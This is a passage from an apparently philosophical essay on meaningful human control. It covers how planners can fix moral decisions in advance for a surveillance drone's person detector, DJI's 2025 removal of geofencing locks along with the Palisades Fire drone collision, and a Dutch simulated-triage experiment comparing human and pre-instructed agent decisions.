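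Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let the people who use those probabilities decide what to do. Suppose a test makes it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be good enough for a vet who inoculates pet monkeys but not for a doctor who inoculates children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the batch once and for all can't serve both. Applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it could reject a batch that is good enough for the monkeys.

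Jeffrey's proposal suits a person detector. A team searching for a lost hiker could use the same software as the surveillance drone. If a shape had a 10% chance of being a person, the rescue drone might have good reason to descend, while the surveillance drone would climb. A manufacturer can't build in one verdict that suits both, but it can supply a probability and let each user set a threshold. Jeffrey admitted that his proposal bore no resemblance to ordinary science, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation. This is less of a problem for detectors because they commonly attach a score to each detection.

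Rudner anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, and that accepting it still requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. Rudner seems to be right about the drone, at least in practice, because somebody has to decide that the detector's numbers are good enough to use in flight.

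Jeffrey's division of labor also requires a user who receives the probability and then decides. If the drone has no radio link, no such person is available during the flight, so the planners have to decide beforehand for every shape the drone will come across, by fixing the ratio of A to B. People still make the moral decision in advance and the machine carries it out, provided that the planners actually choose the ratio. If an engineer chose it years earlier for another customer, the planners have settled only part of the moral question, though they think they have settled all of it.

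### What a threshold leaves out

The threshold applies to a probability, but a detector produces a score. The score can be treated as a probability only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the shapes with a score of 0.3 are people. A detector that is well calibrated in one place can be badly calibrated in another.

Suppose that engineers calibrated the detector on footage of a village in which one shape in ten was a person. If people and objects look much the same everywhere, Bayes' rule gives the probabilities elsewhere. In a desert where one shape in a hundred is a person, a shape that scores 0.3 has a probability of just under 0.04 of being a person. With a threshold of 0.1, the drone would climb unnecessarily. The opposite error is more serious. In a market where half the shapes are people, a shape that scores 0.05 has a probability of about 0.32,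 but the drone would stay low over it.

Planners who don't trust the probabilities can decide without them. Jeffrey discusses the statistician Abraham Wald's *minimax* rule, which selects the action whose worst result is least bad. The worst result of flying low is an intrusion, which counts as 9, and the worst result of climbing is a wasted climb, which counts as 1. Under this rule the drone should always stay high, which would also protect the people a detector would miss. Jeffrey thought the rule was extremely pessimistic but might be right in some circumstances, though he couldn't say which.

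The detector's scores depend on earlier human choices. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish software that follows preprogrammed instructions, which people can usually predict, from software that learns from data. They count selecting a learning system's training examples as a form of prior control. The surveillance drone needs both kinds of software, because its simple flight rule depends on a learned detector. The planners' control therefore depends on prior control by the people who collected and labelled the training pictures, whom the planners have probably never met.

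Some of those people's choices were moral. Somebody had to decide whether to count half a body under an awning, or a driver inside a car, as a person. Engineers who want to prevent collisions may reasonably ignore anyone under a roof. For privacy, however, a family under a tarpaulin in their own courtyard probably matters more than a man crossing a road, and a drone with a detector built to prevent collisions might treat that courtyard as empty. The philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument from inductive risk to choices of this kind. In one of her examples, from dioxin research, pathologists had to judge whether slides of rat liver showed tumors, and their judgments on borderline slides affected the result before anyone applied a significance level.

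The detector's errors may also affect some people more than others. In an invented example, a detector misses 2% of people who are standing and 20% of people who are sitting or lying down, and a tenth of the villagers are sitting or lying down. It misses only 3.8% of people overall, but more than half of those it misses come from that tenth, who may well be old or sick. Lowering the detection threshold would reduce the misses but cause more needless climbs, and it wouldn't necessarily make the miss rates of the two groups more equal. A separate threshold for people who are sitting or lying down would require the drone to recognize them, which it does badly.

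Planners can deal with some of these problems by testing the detector under the conditions of the mission. A test from 30 m is weak evidence of performance from 100 m, and dusk, unfamiliar clothing and a different kind of ground may matter as much as height. Planners should also ask for error rates by group and stop the detector from learning during the flight. Miller (2025), writing about weapons, suggests that a system that can't update itself during a mission may be less unpredictable.

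Even then, planners control only the rate of errors and, to some extent, who suffers them. They don't choose the particular woman whom the drone mistakes for sacks. A strict reading of the 2023 chapter's ban on autonomous behavior that influences a moral decision would exclude the detector, because its mistakes determine whom the drone films from close by. It seems more reasonable to require that people knowingly accept the detector's error rates, just as they accept that some fraction of any batch of equipment will fail. But this standard is weaker than requiring the machine's part to have no moral consequences.

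### Telling civilians from fighters

The rule protects civilians, so the planners may want the drone to continue flying low over enemy fighters. The drone would then have to distinguish fighters from civilians, which is much harder than detecting people. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) describes the difficult cases, including guerrillas without uniforms, soldiers who have surrendered, and civilians who have lost their immunity by joining the fighting.

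Dombrovszki nonetheless thinks the task may be no harder than driving in a city, where a machine must understand a police officer's signals and allow for drivers who break the rules. On this view, everyone in a war has an interest in a clear distinction between combatants and others. That is doubtful. Most drivers want others to know what they are about to do, but a guerrilla without a uniform benefits from looking like a civilian, and van Diggelen and colleagues mention enemies who use human shields and hide fighters in hospitals.

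Transponders, analysis of people's behavior, multiple sensors, and limits on where and when the machine operates could all help. Limits on place and time suit advance planning best because people can set them without relying on a detector. Transponders can identify friendly troops, but they don't help identify villagers who don't carry them.

Miller has a more general reason for doubt. He argues that moral properties don't reduce to physical ones, so people can only program a machine to comply with non-moral *proxies* for moral requirements. In his example, a weapon may shoot only at armed bipeds in light blue uniforms with no other bipeds nearby. He adds that nobody has found a robust correlation between moral properties and such proxies. This seems too pessimistic for some narrow settings. If one side wears light blue and the civilians left long ago, a uniform may be a tolerable proxy for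 being a fighter, though it is useless in a village where the fighters dress like farmers.

A weapon is the obvious proxy, but a fixed-lens camera on the surveillance drone may not show a rifle from the permitted height. The drone would then have to fly lower over people before it could detect whether they were armed, and so whether it was allowed to fly that low.

A rule of treating everyone as a civilian avoids this, and the threshold formula gives a rough idea of how much intelligence the rule would lose. Suppose there is no doubt that somebody is there, that losing the close view of a fighter is no worse than a needless climb, and that intruding on a civilian is still nine times as bad. The drone should then stay low only if it puts the probability that the person is a fighter above 90%. A camera that can barely make out a rifle will rarely justify that much confidence, so the rule loses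 little. But if losing sight of a fighter is as bad as intruding on a civilian, the threshold falls to 50%, and the rule may lose a good deal of intelligence. The planners have to choose between these valuations before take-off, because no sensor can determine which is right.

### Can a rule contain moral judgment?

Better cameras and detectors would reduce all of these problems, but *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) gives a reason to expect trouble even if the drone never misidentified anyone. Following Aristotle, McDowell denies that a set of rules can capture a reasonably mature moral outlook. However subtle and thoughtful the rules are, he argues, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically seems wrong. Philosophers call this the *uncodifiability* of morality. Just as a rule about sacred buildings failed to cover the funeral procession, a rule about people might make the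 drone climb away from an injured man who is waving a sheet at it.

Graff (2024) applies McDowell's idea to machines. A programmed rule links a finite number of feature types to an action, but some of what matters morally is unique to the case, especially in personal relationships. Graff imagines a care robot whose patient refuses his medicine. Whether the robot should alert the family depends partly on how clearly the patient is thinking and how overbearing his relatives are. A programmer could write a more general rule that applies when the family is appropriately concerned, but would then need rules for what counts as appropriate concern.

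Training a machine on examples avoids writing out the rules, but the machine may not learn the point of the examples. In another of Graff's cases, a robot is trained to stop a patient from buying food that contains gluten, but it learns to respond to anything that looks like bread. When gluten-free bread comes on the market, the robot stops the patient from buying that too. Graff argues that people can correct each other by explaining what was wrong, whereas a trained network can only be trained further and gives no sign of having understood. This argument is less convincing for current language models, which can discuss their mistakes, though explaining a mistake well doesn't guarantee that they will behave better. It still applies to the kind of image classifier a drone might use to detect people.

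In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons on the grounds that people can't codify moral judgment, so a machine can't exercise it. Their other argument, which Dombrovszki recounts, would hold even if people could codify it. They imagine a sociopath who joins an army fighting for a just cause. He obeys the rules of war and fights effectively, but he never sees the harm an act would do to someone as a reason against it. They argue that anyone who objects to sending him to war should also object to sending a machine, because a machine can't act for the right reasons either. Dombrovszki objects that driverless cars may also have to make life-and-death decisions, so the argument isn't specific to weapons.

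Both arguments work best against machines that replace human moral judgment. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe such a version of the surveillance drone, an *artificial moral agent* that would set its own altitude without a briefing. When planners make the moral decisions in advance, they exercise the judgment and have the reasons. A council may install a speed bump for the sake of children, and nobody minds that the bump itself is indifferent to them. The drone is more complicated, but its indifference matters less if people have made the moral decision and the machine only applies it.

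McDowell's argument still applies to the planners' written rules, because a flight rule is a small moral code. One reply is that the code only needs to be good enough for a short flight over one village. Graff accepts something like this, arguing that machines may manage without moral sensitivity where people can list nearly all the features that might matter and state their relevance without exceptions. Graff expects to find such domains mainly where an organization acts on behalf of the public and individual discretion is inappropriate.

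Choosing the height of a surveillance flight comes fairly close. The drone has no personal relationship with anyone below, and the planners don't want it to favor anyone. They can also restrict the mission to the drone's *moral operational design domain*, the 2023 chapter's term for the conditions under which a system, given its design, behaves in a morally acceptable way. The planners could count how many what-if scenarios require a new exception. If exceptions keep turning up, they should probably choose a smaller area or keep the drone high throughout.

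Graff warns, however, that public decisions can also require discretion. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of child benefit fraud. Most had made simple administrative errors. Several members of parliament and journalists concluded that this happened partly because officials relied on checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to consider individual cases.

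A drone's instructions have to cover more than a soldier's orders because the drone can't fill gaps with the kind of judgment that produced them. Orders to people are incomplete too. A commander who tells a soldier to keep a drone high over civilians won't have mentioned injured men with sheets, but the soldier can use that judgment to decide what to do, and commanders count on this when they keep their orders short.

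People also make mistakes. Purves and his colleagues concede that machines may make fewer factual mistakes than soldiers and carry out sound decisions better, and that these advantages could outweigh their objection. The same comparison applies to the camera drone. A tired operator who fails to notice one person in ten may intrude on more villagers than a detector that misses one in 26, even if the drone handles the occasional funeral badly.

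Graff answers that fallible people can learn from correction in a way that machines can't. This is a weaker objection to dividing the mission in advance, because the planners are people and can learn from one mission to the next. They can review the flight, discuss with the villagers or a lawyer what went wrong, and write a better rule. But the drone's log won't list the people the detector missed. To find them, somebody has to watch the close-up footage of villagers that the planners had hoped never to record.

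## Flight limits built into civilian drones

A drone can determine its own position far more reliably than it can recognize a person, so rules about where it may fly avoid most of the problems with detectors. From 2013, the Chinese company DJI used software to keep the drones it sold to the public out of the airspace around airports, prisons and government buildings, a technique called *geofencing*. In January 2025, DJI dropped the hard limits in the United States and let pilots decide whether to enter those areas. It had about 70% of the global drone market at the time, according to NBC 7's *Drone company's software will no longer stop flights over wildfires*.

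The limits concerned safety and security more than privacy, so a pilot could still hover over a neighbor's garden if it was outside the restricted zones. DJI decided in advance only where the drone could not fly, and the pilot controlled the rest of the flight. A military planner who forbids low flight over civilians, by contrast, sends out a drone that flies on its own.

### How the lock worked

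Fortune (2015) described a drone that used its GPS receiver to compare its location with a map of no-fly zones. Its app warned the pilot when the drone was in or near a zone, and the drone would not enter a zone or take off inside one.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, closes some airspace temporarily, for instance over a stadium or a wildfire. In November 2015 DJI began adding these temporary restrictions to its maps. A drone received them only if its owner connected to the internet, so two identical drones in the same place could have different restrictions, depending on when each was last online.

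Some pilots had good reasons to enter a zone. In some zones they could unlock the drone themselves, but in the strictest they had to apply to DJI and wait for an unlocking license. In *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying*, Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, told Hollister that a human looked at every application and that the company tried to process each one within an hour, around the clock.

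Kedmey (2015), in *Drone maker disables flights over Washington DC after White House crash*, reports that DJI announced new flight limits two days after one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015. Its drones would no longer fly within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington or near more than 10,000 airports. No regulator told DJI to set these limits. The company decided for all its customers that protecting aircraft and government buildings mattered more than whatever a customer wanted to do in those areas, unless its staff agreed to an exception.

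| Decision | Before January 13, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Which US airspace is legally closed | FAA | FAA |
| Which zones the app shows | DJI | FAA, whose data DJI displays |
| Whether the drone may enter a strict zone | DJI | Pilot, after a warning |
| Who is legally responsible for the flight | Pilot | Pilot |

### Why DJI gave the decision back

DJI (2025) announced that its former no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones". A pilot can ignore the warning but still needs the FAA's authorization to fly there legally. DJI began making the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier. It reports no evidence of increased risk there but gives no figures.

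The company mainly argued that aviation law makes the operator responsible. Welsh pointed out that a Cessna doesn't restrict where its pilot can fly. This describes the law fairly, but a Cessna pilot has had a good deal of training, while Welsh said in the same interview that anyone could buy a DJI drone in an electronics shop and be flying it 30 minutes later.

The argument about delay is stronger. Welsh estimated that about half of US urban areas lie in controlled airspace, where even a quick flight over a roof needs the FAA's permission. A roof surveyor could get that permission instantly through LAANC, an automated system, but then had to wait for DJI as well. If the permission covered one hour and DJI took an hour to answer, the surveyor lost the job.

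The delay could matter much more for rescuers. Wayne Baker, DJI's public safety integration director, gave the example of searching for a missing autistic child in bad weather. DJI had set up a program to speed up access for such users, but pilots still had problems when they changed logins or went to another area, as crews do when they help a neighboring agency in a disaster.

Neither man could name a case in which someone had died because of the delay. DJI keeps a map of more than 1,000 reported drone rescues since 2013. Most of them happened while the locks were in force, so the map is evidence that drones help rescuers, not that the locks hindered them. Still, this kind of harm leaves little evidence, because nobody can know whether a grounded drone would have found the child sooner.

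DJI had also based its airport zones on an international standard that didn't always match the FAA's data, and it conceded that the mismatch confused pilots about where they could fly. Switching to the FAA's data fixed that problem, but DJI could have done so and kept the locks.

Welsh also argued that geofencing could never stop a bad actor, who could wrap the GPS receiver in tin foil. That is true but mostly irrelevant, since DJI says it created the system to prevent people from entering restricted airspace unintentionally. Critics worried about these people too. In Commercial UAV News' *Dedrone's Mary-Lou Smulders Discusses the Impact of DJI's Geofencing Decision*, Smulders, whose company sells drone-detection equipment, worried about flights around airports, where geofencing used to block pilots. Brett Schreiber, a San Diego lawyer, told NBC 7 that a warning is "the least-effective option".

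Drone counts from wildfires don't settle the dispute. Cal Fire, California's state fire agency, counted 125 drone incursions over wildfires from 2018 to 2024, and 168 in a few days over two Los Angeles fires in January 2025. All of these happened before DJI removed its locks. The locks clearly failed to keep many drones away, but the counts don't show how many of the 168 were DJI drones with up-to-date maps, or how many other flights the locks prevented.

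US regulators have consistently put the responsibility on pilots. Formal drone rules were sparse in 2013. By January 2025, the FAA required pilots to pass a safety test, keep the drone in sight and get authorization for restricted airspace. It also required all but the lightest drones to broadcast Remote ID, a kind of electronic license plate. The agency told NBC 7 that it did not require manufacturers to include geofencing. The approach had not changed much by May 2026, when the Interior Department's *No Drone Zone Near Wildfires* (2026) urged the public to keep drones away from fires and warned that temporary restrictions might prohibit such flights.

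### The collision over Los Angeles

On January 9, 2025, four days before DJI's change took effect, one of its small drones hit a firefighting plane. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), Peter Akemann launched the drone from the top of a parking structure in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades Fire. He flew it at least 2,500 m toward Pacific Palisades and lost sight of it. The drone then hit the plane, a water-dropping Super Scooper from Quebec with two people on board, and left a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the left wing.

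The plane landed safely, but the repairs cost at least $65,169. NBC 7 reported that all aerial firefighting stopped for 30 minutes and that the plane was out of service for four days. Akemann pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft. A judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison (Courthouse News, *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash*, 2025).

A notice from the FAA (2025) closed an area over the fire, from the ground up to 7,000 feet, starting at 8:20 that morning. This restriction was in force at both reported times of the collision. The fire department put the collision at about 1 p.m., according to HeliOps' *Drone strikes firefighting aircraft over Palisades Fire*, while the Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Canadair CL-415 C-GQBE, Thursday 9 January 2025* (2025) gives 2:38 p.m.

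It is less clear whether the drone was inside the closed area. The U.S. Forest Service's *Busy Airspace* describes the flight as a violation of the restriction. The Justice Department writes only that restrictions prohibited drones near the fires. In *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, an article for the pilots' association AOPA, Moore found that the plane's path appeared to have stayed clear of the restricted areas. However, Moore dates the collision a day too early.

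The coordinates in the notice help explain the disagreement. The parking structure was about 1.5 km south of the zone's nearest corner. A flight of 2,500 m toward Pacific Palisades would have ended close to the zone's southern edge, where a small difference in direction could have decided whether the drone was inside it. However, an earlier FAA notice, from January 8, closed an area that reached more than 2.5 km further south there. It was due to run until January 21, and the later notice doesn't list it as replaced. If it still applied, the drone was probably well inside closed airspace. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which normally investigates such accidents, left this one to the FBI and planned no report that could settle where the aircraft met.

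DJI deliberately kept its built-in limit weak here. Welsh told Hollister that the company had put a zone over the fires that pilots could unlock themselves. Firefighters often need to fly their own drones there, and a hard lock might have hampered them without stopping sightseers whose drones had never downloaded it. Even with a current map, Akemann could have unlocked his drone. His lawyers cited his reliance on the geofencing and "the failure of that feature", according to TechYes' *Drone crashed into la wildfire plane plea deal*. The Justice Department did not say in its account whether his drone had received the zone.

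A hard lock with a current map would have stopped the drone at the zone's edge, but that would have prevented the collision only if the plane was inside the zone. A zone that pilots could unlock themselves would have depended on Akemann having second thoughts. His lawyer said he only wanted to see whether a friend's house had burned down, so having to confirm on screen that he was entitled to fly over a wildfire might have deterred him.

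A limit on the distance between drone and pilot would probably have been more useful. It needs no map or internet connection, and pilots already have to keep their drones in sight. It might also have prevented a collision in September 2017, when a DJI drone hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter near Staten Island during temporary flight restrictions for the UN General Assembly. DJI's function for temporary restrictions was off at the time (NTSB, 2017). According to AOPA's *Drone far beyond sight during Black Hawk collision*, the pilot had flown the drone far out of sight, steering by the map on a tablet, and had never used any other airspace app. Such a map doesn't distinguish open airspace from airspace whose restriction was never loaded.

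Some wildfires have no flight restriction for a drone to download. The Interior Department's *As Wildfire Season Continues to Heat up, Interior Partners with Industry* explains that firefighters control 98% of wildfires within 24 hours, before fire managers request a restriction. The department therefore began sending its own fire reports to DJI's system through data companies. This made DJI's zones more current, but a drone still had to be online to receive them.

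### Who should make the advance decision

A drone can easily measure its position, but it can't tell from that why it is being flown. A search team and a sightseer at the same coordinates therefore got the same refusal. DJI relied on people to tell them apart, but those people were far from the missing child and had other applications to process. The search team was held to a rule that didn't fit its mission and also had to wait for a human, which is the delay that deciding in advance is supposed to avoid.

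A manufacturer can impose flight limits quickly, as DJI did after the White House crash, but it can remove them just as easily. Welsh summed up the regulators' attitude as "You chose to do it. Therefore, you can choose to remove it." A manufacturer's limits also apply only to its own customers. Welsh complained, with some justification, that nobody seemed to mind where a French or American drone could fly.

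The regulator has a better claim to decide, because it closes the airspace, knows whom it has authorized, and answers to the public. Welsh suspected that regulators had found geofencing too complicated, and said that reviewing every unlocking request would be an enormous burden. But for flights near airports, much of that work came from pilots having to ask for permission twice. If the FAA's automated approval also unlocked the drone, the second review would be unnecessary. Emergency flights not covered by that system would still need a quick exception.

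Exempting rescue drones from flight locks carries its own risk. During the Texas floods of July 2025, an authorized search drone malfunctioned and hit a Black Hawk helicopter over the disaster area, DroneXL (2025) later reported. Early reports had blamed an unauthorized private pilot. A lock that exempted rescuers would have allowed this flight.

Pilots know why they are flying but may not know the airspace. In September 2025 Devin Montgomery flew a drone near a Homeland Security office in Oregon, inside a temporary flight restriction with a one-mile radius. His defense lawyer, Haub (2025), wrote to the judge in *United States v. Devin P. Montgomery* that Montgomery had believed his Chinese-made drone would not operate in a restricted area. The mistake is plausible after a decade in which the most popular drones did block such flights, though a lawyer asking for a light sentence has a reason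 to claim it. Pilots who still expect the drone to block them may take a successful take-off as permission, which would make removing the locks more dangerous than never having had them.

Hollister asked why DJI hadn't kept the locks at least for the most sensitive sites, such as the White House. Welsh replied that the company had considered it but didn't want to take the responsibility away from the operator. Baker added that military bases put up their own fences and car manufacturers don't do it for them. This is a good reason for the government to make the decision instead of DJI, but not a reason to have no lock.

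The case for a lock is strongest at a place like the White House, where a drone could do great harm, few people have a legitimate reason to fly, and the boundary rarely changes. A drone over a wildfire may be as dangerous, but the boundary moves and firefighters fly some of the drones themselves. A regulator could therefore require hard locks at a short list of permanent sites and rely on warnings and quick approvals elsewhere. Those locks wouldn't have protected the Super Scooper, because a list of permanent sites can't include future wildfires.

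## Pandemic triage: an agent instructed beforehand compared with shared decisions

DJI changed its rules for everyone at once, so its locks never ran alongside another arrangement. The closest thing to a controlled test of having humans make the moral decisions in advance took place in a simulated emergency unit. In February 2021, during the second wave of COVID-19, the Netherlands was preparing for "code black", when hospitals would no longer have enough beds for everyone who needed one. The government's protocol for choosing between patients on non-medical grounds caused heated public debate, though hospitals never had to use it. That month, researchers at TNO had 21 people make such choices on a laptop. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) report the experiment in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*.

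The participants were 19 to 47 years old, and none worked in medicine or studied it. Each played the physician on duty and did triage, which means deciding who gets which care when there isn't enough for everyone. In every round, 16 infected patients arrived, and each had to go to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. Patients could get worse or die while waiting. A card showed each patient's symptoms, fitness, age, gender, family situation, profession and a short life story. Participants had a simplified version of the Dutch guidelines and could use their own judgment where these gave no answer.

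They worked under four arrangements:

- The participant worked alone.
- A software agent showed statistics about earlier patients and gave advice, and the participant decided.
- The participant and an agent divided the patients. The agent passed on patients whose scores were close together, and it alerted the participant when no suitable bed was free.
- An agent that had the participant's instructions decided about every patient, and the participant could only watch.

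Everyone worked alone first and went through the other three arrangements in random order.

Instructing a machine beforehand demands more of people in triage than in the surveillance drone's mission. The drone's planners settle one conflict and leave the flying to the machine. In triage, nearly every decision is moral, because a bed given to one patient is unavailable to the next, so the participant's instructions to the agent had to cover almost the whole job.

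### Eight statements and a scoring rule

The researchers collected these instructions after the round in which people worked alone, by asking about four social factors: age, gender, marital status and profession. For each factor, participants first said whether it should matter when intensive-care beds are scarce. Those who answered yes then chose a direction, for example whether people under 60 were more or less eligible than people over 60. This is a simple form of *value elicitation*, which means having people state their values in a form that a machine can use.

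Software immediately turned the answers into a personal agent for each participant. The agent scored every patient as

score = S + P/5

where S is 1 for mild symptoms, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. P is the sum of five numbers between −1 and +1, one each for age, profession, fitness, gender and marital status. A patient with a score of 3 or more went to intensive care, one with at least 2 but less than 3 went to the ward, and everyone else went home. If the right kind of bed was full, the patient got the next level of care down. For participants who thought age or profession shouldn't matter, the agent used the guidelines' own values, which favored younger people and health workers infected on duty.

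A participant's answers can reverse who gets a ward bed. In one of the paper's examples, a participant would favor older people, women, married people and care workers. A single male librarian of 28, with moderate symptoms and low fitness, scores 2 − 4/5 = 1.2 and goes home. A married nurse of 62 with the same symptoms and fitness scores 2 + 3/5 = 2.6 and gets a ward bed. If a participant thought that none of the four factors should matter, the librarian would score exactly 2 under the same formula and get a ward bed. The nurse would score 1.8 and go home, unless she caught the virus at work.

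But participants chose only the direction in which each factor counted. The researchers chose the weights and the cut-offs, which mattered at least as much. A severely ill patient starts at the cut-off for intensive care, so any negative total from the other factors sends that patient to the ward. If the participant had no preferences, a severely ill 65-year-old of average fitness who wasn't a health worker infected on duty would score 2.9. The agent would put this patient on the ward even with all three intensive-care beds empty. Nobody asked the participants whether they wanted that. The question about age also divided people only at 60, but the rule had five age bands, so someone who merely favored people under 60 got an agent that ranked teenagers above people in their thirties.

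Someone other than the person giving the instructions had settled much of the moral question, as an engineer does when setting the default threshold in a person detector.

### Three measures of control

Van den Bosch and colleagues investigated whether meaningful human control is measurable, and they divided it into three parts. *Subjective control* is how much control people feel they have, and it includes whether they are content with the decisions afterward. *Normative control* is the ability to make the team follow an outside authority's rules, here the triage guidelines. *Moral control* is the ability to make the team act on one's own values. The researchers also asked about *moral load*, the effort people put into considering and applying moral principles.

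| Arrangement | Decisions that followed the guidelines | Patients who survived | Moral load | Agreement with stated values (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Fewest | Fewer than with advice or divided patients | Higher | −0.02 |
| Advised by an agent | More than alone | More than alone | Higher | 0.12 |
| Patients divided | Most | More than alone | Higher | −0.22 |
| Pre-instructed agent | No clear difference from alone | No clear difference from alone | Lowest | −0.14 |

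To measure compliance with the guidelines, the researchers had an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years of experience judge which decisions would be acceptable for each of the 64 patient cards. Only 54% of all decisions complied, largely because there weren't enough beds. Compliance differed clearly between the arrangements (F(3,60) = 18.79). Teams that divided the patients did best, ahead of advised participants (t(20) = 3.31) and far ahead of the pre-instructed agent (t(20) = 8.37). The pre-instructed agent did not do significantly better than people working alone (t(20) = 1.57).

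The most informative of these comparisons is between the pre-instructed agent working alone and the agent dividing the patients with a person, because the agent used the same scoring rule in both. The best team also relied on instructions given beforehand, with a person deciding the close cases. This is evidence against relying on such instructions alone when somebody is available to help, but not against giving them.

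Even this comparison is flawed, because each arrangement had its own series of 16 patients, which was the same for every participant. The researchers made the four series similar but did not rotate them among the arrangements. If one series was slightly harder, it would have lowered the results of its arrangement for all 21 participants, and the statistical tests would not have revealed this.

The agent also violated the guidelines when its user's instructions contradicted them. A participant who favored older patients, for example, got an agent that reversed the guidelines' ranking by age. One agent can't score well on both normative and moral control if its user disagrees with the guidelines. However, the comparison favored the agent in terms of practice, because the unaided participants were always beginners on their first round.

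Survival in the simulation followed a similar pattern (F(3,18) = 33.7). More patients survived when participants had advice (t(20) = 7.1) or divided the patients with the agent (t(20) = 2.26) than when they worked alone. The difference between the pre-instructed agent and unaided work was just short of significant (t(20) = 2.03, p = .06), and the other comparisons suggest that, if anything, the agent saved slightly fewer patients. The researchers don't claim that the model that determined which patients survived is medically valid. Participants with advice also had statistics that they lacked when working alone, so better information may explain their success as much as who made the decision.

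### Less moral load, but no clear loss of felt control

Moral load was lower with the pre-instructed agent than with any other arrangement. The overall difference was significant (χ²(3) = 9.44, p < .05), as were all three comparisons with the pre-instructed agent (Z between −2.48 and −2.91). The other arrangements did not differ clearly from one another.

It's unclear whether a low moral load is good. It could mean that instructions spare people distress, which would matter a great deal to a physician after weeks of code black, or that people stop thinking about the patients. The questionnaire can't distinguish between the two. Three of its four statements were about choices the participants had made, such as "I felt uncomfortable with some of my choices". Someone who watches an agent make all the choices has little reason to agree with such statements. These participants made their moral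 decisions when they answered the eight statements, and nobody measured the moral load of doing so.

Participants also liked the round with the pre-instructed agent least and found it least believable (both p < .01). Several told the experimenter that they felt less involved. But participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between arrangements (χ²(3) = 6.17), nor did their satisfaction with four randomly chosen decisions from each round (χ²(3) = 3.74).

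Van den Bosch and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their measures of subjective control were sensitive enough to tell the designs apart. This is hard to accept because the differences they cite are mainly in believability, engagement and moral load. The control questionnaire also covered time pressure, keeping an overview and whether care was well distributed, but had no direct question about control. Someone who only watched might score well on all of these. The researchers concede that at least one question may be a poor indicator. With so few participants, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that there was none.

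The pre-instructed agent differed from the other arrangements in two ways. Participants gave their instructions beforehand, and they could not intervene afterward. Either difference may explain why they disliked it. Watching without being able to act is probably unpleasant in itself, but dividing a mission in advance doesn't require people to watch. A drone planner, for example, can do something else until the drone lands. An arrangement in which participants instructed the agent but could overrule it would have helped to separate the two effects.

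The simulation's conditions also favored real-time control. Participants had a working connection, a view of the whole unit and, by their own account, not too much time pressure. They were laypeople, and trained physicians might have exercised better control under any of the arrangements. The experiment therefore gives a rough idea of what a team loses by deciding everything in advance when it doesn't have to, but it doesn't show how a team should proceed when the connection fails.

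### Keeping a bed for somebody worse

Some of the participants' violations may have been good decisions. The guidelines prescribe intensive care for a severely ill patient who is relatively fit. According to Van den Bosch and colleagues, many participants realized that following this rule strictly would leave them without intensive-care beds later. If they thought such a patient would survive on the ward, they sent the patient there and kept the bed free. They knew that a shift usually brought between 12 and 20 patients, so they could guess how many were still to come.

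An example with invented figures shows when it makes sense to keep the last intensive care bed free for a sicker patient who may arrive later. Suppose the patient now waiting has an 80% chance of surviving in intensive care and a 70% chance on the ward. The sicker patient would have a 60% chance in intensive care and a 10% chance on the ward. Using the bed now adds 0.1 expected survivors. Keeping it free adds 0.5 × q, where q is the probability that the sicker patient arrives before another bed becomes available, so keeping it free is better if q is above 0.2.

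The agent could not do this, because its rule contained nothing like q. It gave a free bed to whoever qualified for one. The nurse who judged the cards did not know how many beds were free either, so wisely keeping a bed counted as a violation. The researchers believe that people who departed from the guidelines for one patient achieved better compliance for the whole group, but they admit that their design can't establish whether participants used this strategy or whether it worked.

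If they did, the agent failed more because of these particular instructions than because of a limit of deciding in advance. Everyone knew that the beds would run out. A planner could have reserved the last bed for patients who would probably die without it, or had the agent estimate q from the arrivals so far. The eight statements let participants express a view on librarians and nurses, but not on whether or how to plan for the next patient.

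### Stated values that left no trace

The researchers measured moral control by comparing each decision with the participant's own answers. If a participant favored married people, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, to the ward 0, and home −1. The average scores were near zero in every arrangement. They did not differ significantly from zero overall (F(1,20) = 0.45) or from one another (F(3,18) = 2.49, p = .09).

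This seems to be a serious problem for any arrangement that depends on people stating their values in advance. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that participants may have had no moral beliefs about such things as marital status, or that the patient cards may have been too abstract to stir any feeling. They favor a third explanation, that simply asking people how they value a social characteristic doesn't make them reflect deeply enough.

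These explanations may account for the rounds in which people made the decisions, but not for the pre-instructed agent's score of −0.14. That agent applied the participant's answers whether or not the participant had thought about them or believed them, so a measure that could detect stated values in a set of decisions should have detected them there.

The measure is therefore probably at fault. The agent's formula gave symptoms far more weight than any social factor, but the scoring, as published, makes no allowance for symptoms. A favored patient with mild symptoms who sensibly went home would have counted as a violation. With nine beds for 16 patients, many favored patients had to go home anyway.

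The near-zero scores thus don't establish that people act against the values they state. They show that nobody could tell from the decisions, at least with this measure, whether the agent had followed its instructions. This is a serious problem for the advance split, because van der Waa and colleagues expect people to see that the machine complies, and here even the researchers could not. A better check would be to change one answer, run the same patients through the agent again, and count how many are assigned to a different bed.

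### Learning values from choices

One can infer people's values from their decisions about example cases instead of asking them what they value. Van den Bosch and colleagues think something like this would have been better. Research on kidney transplants suggests it would help but not solve the problem.

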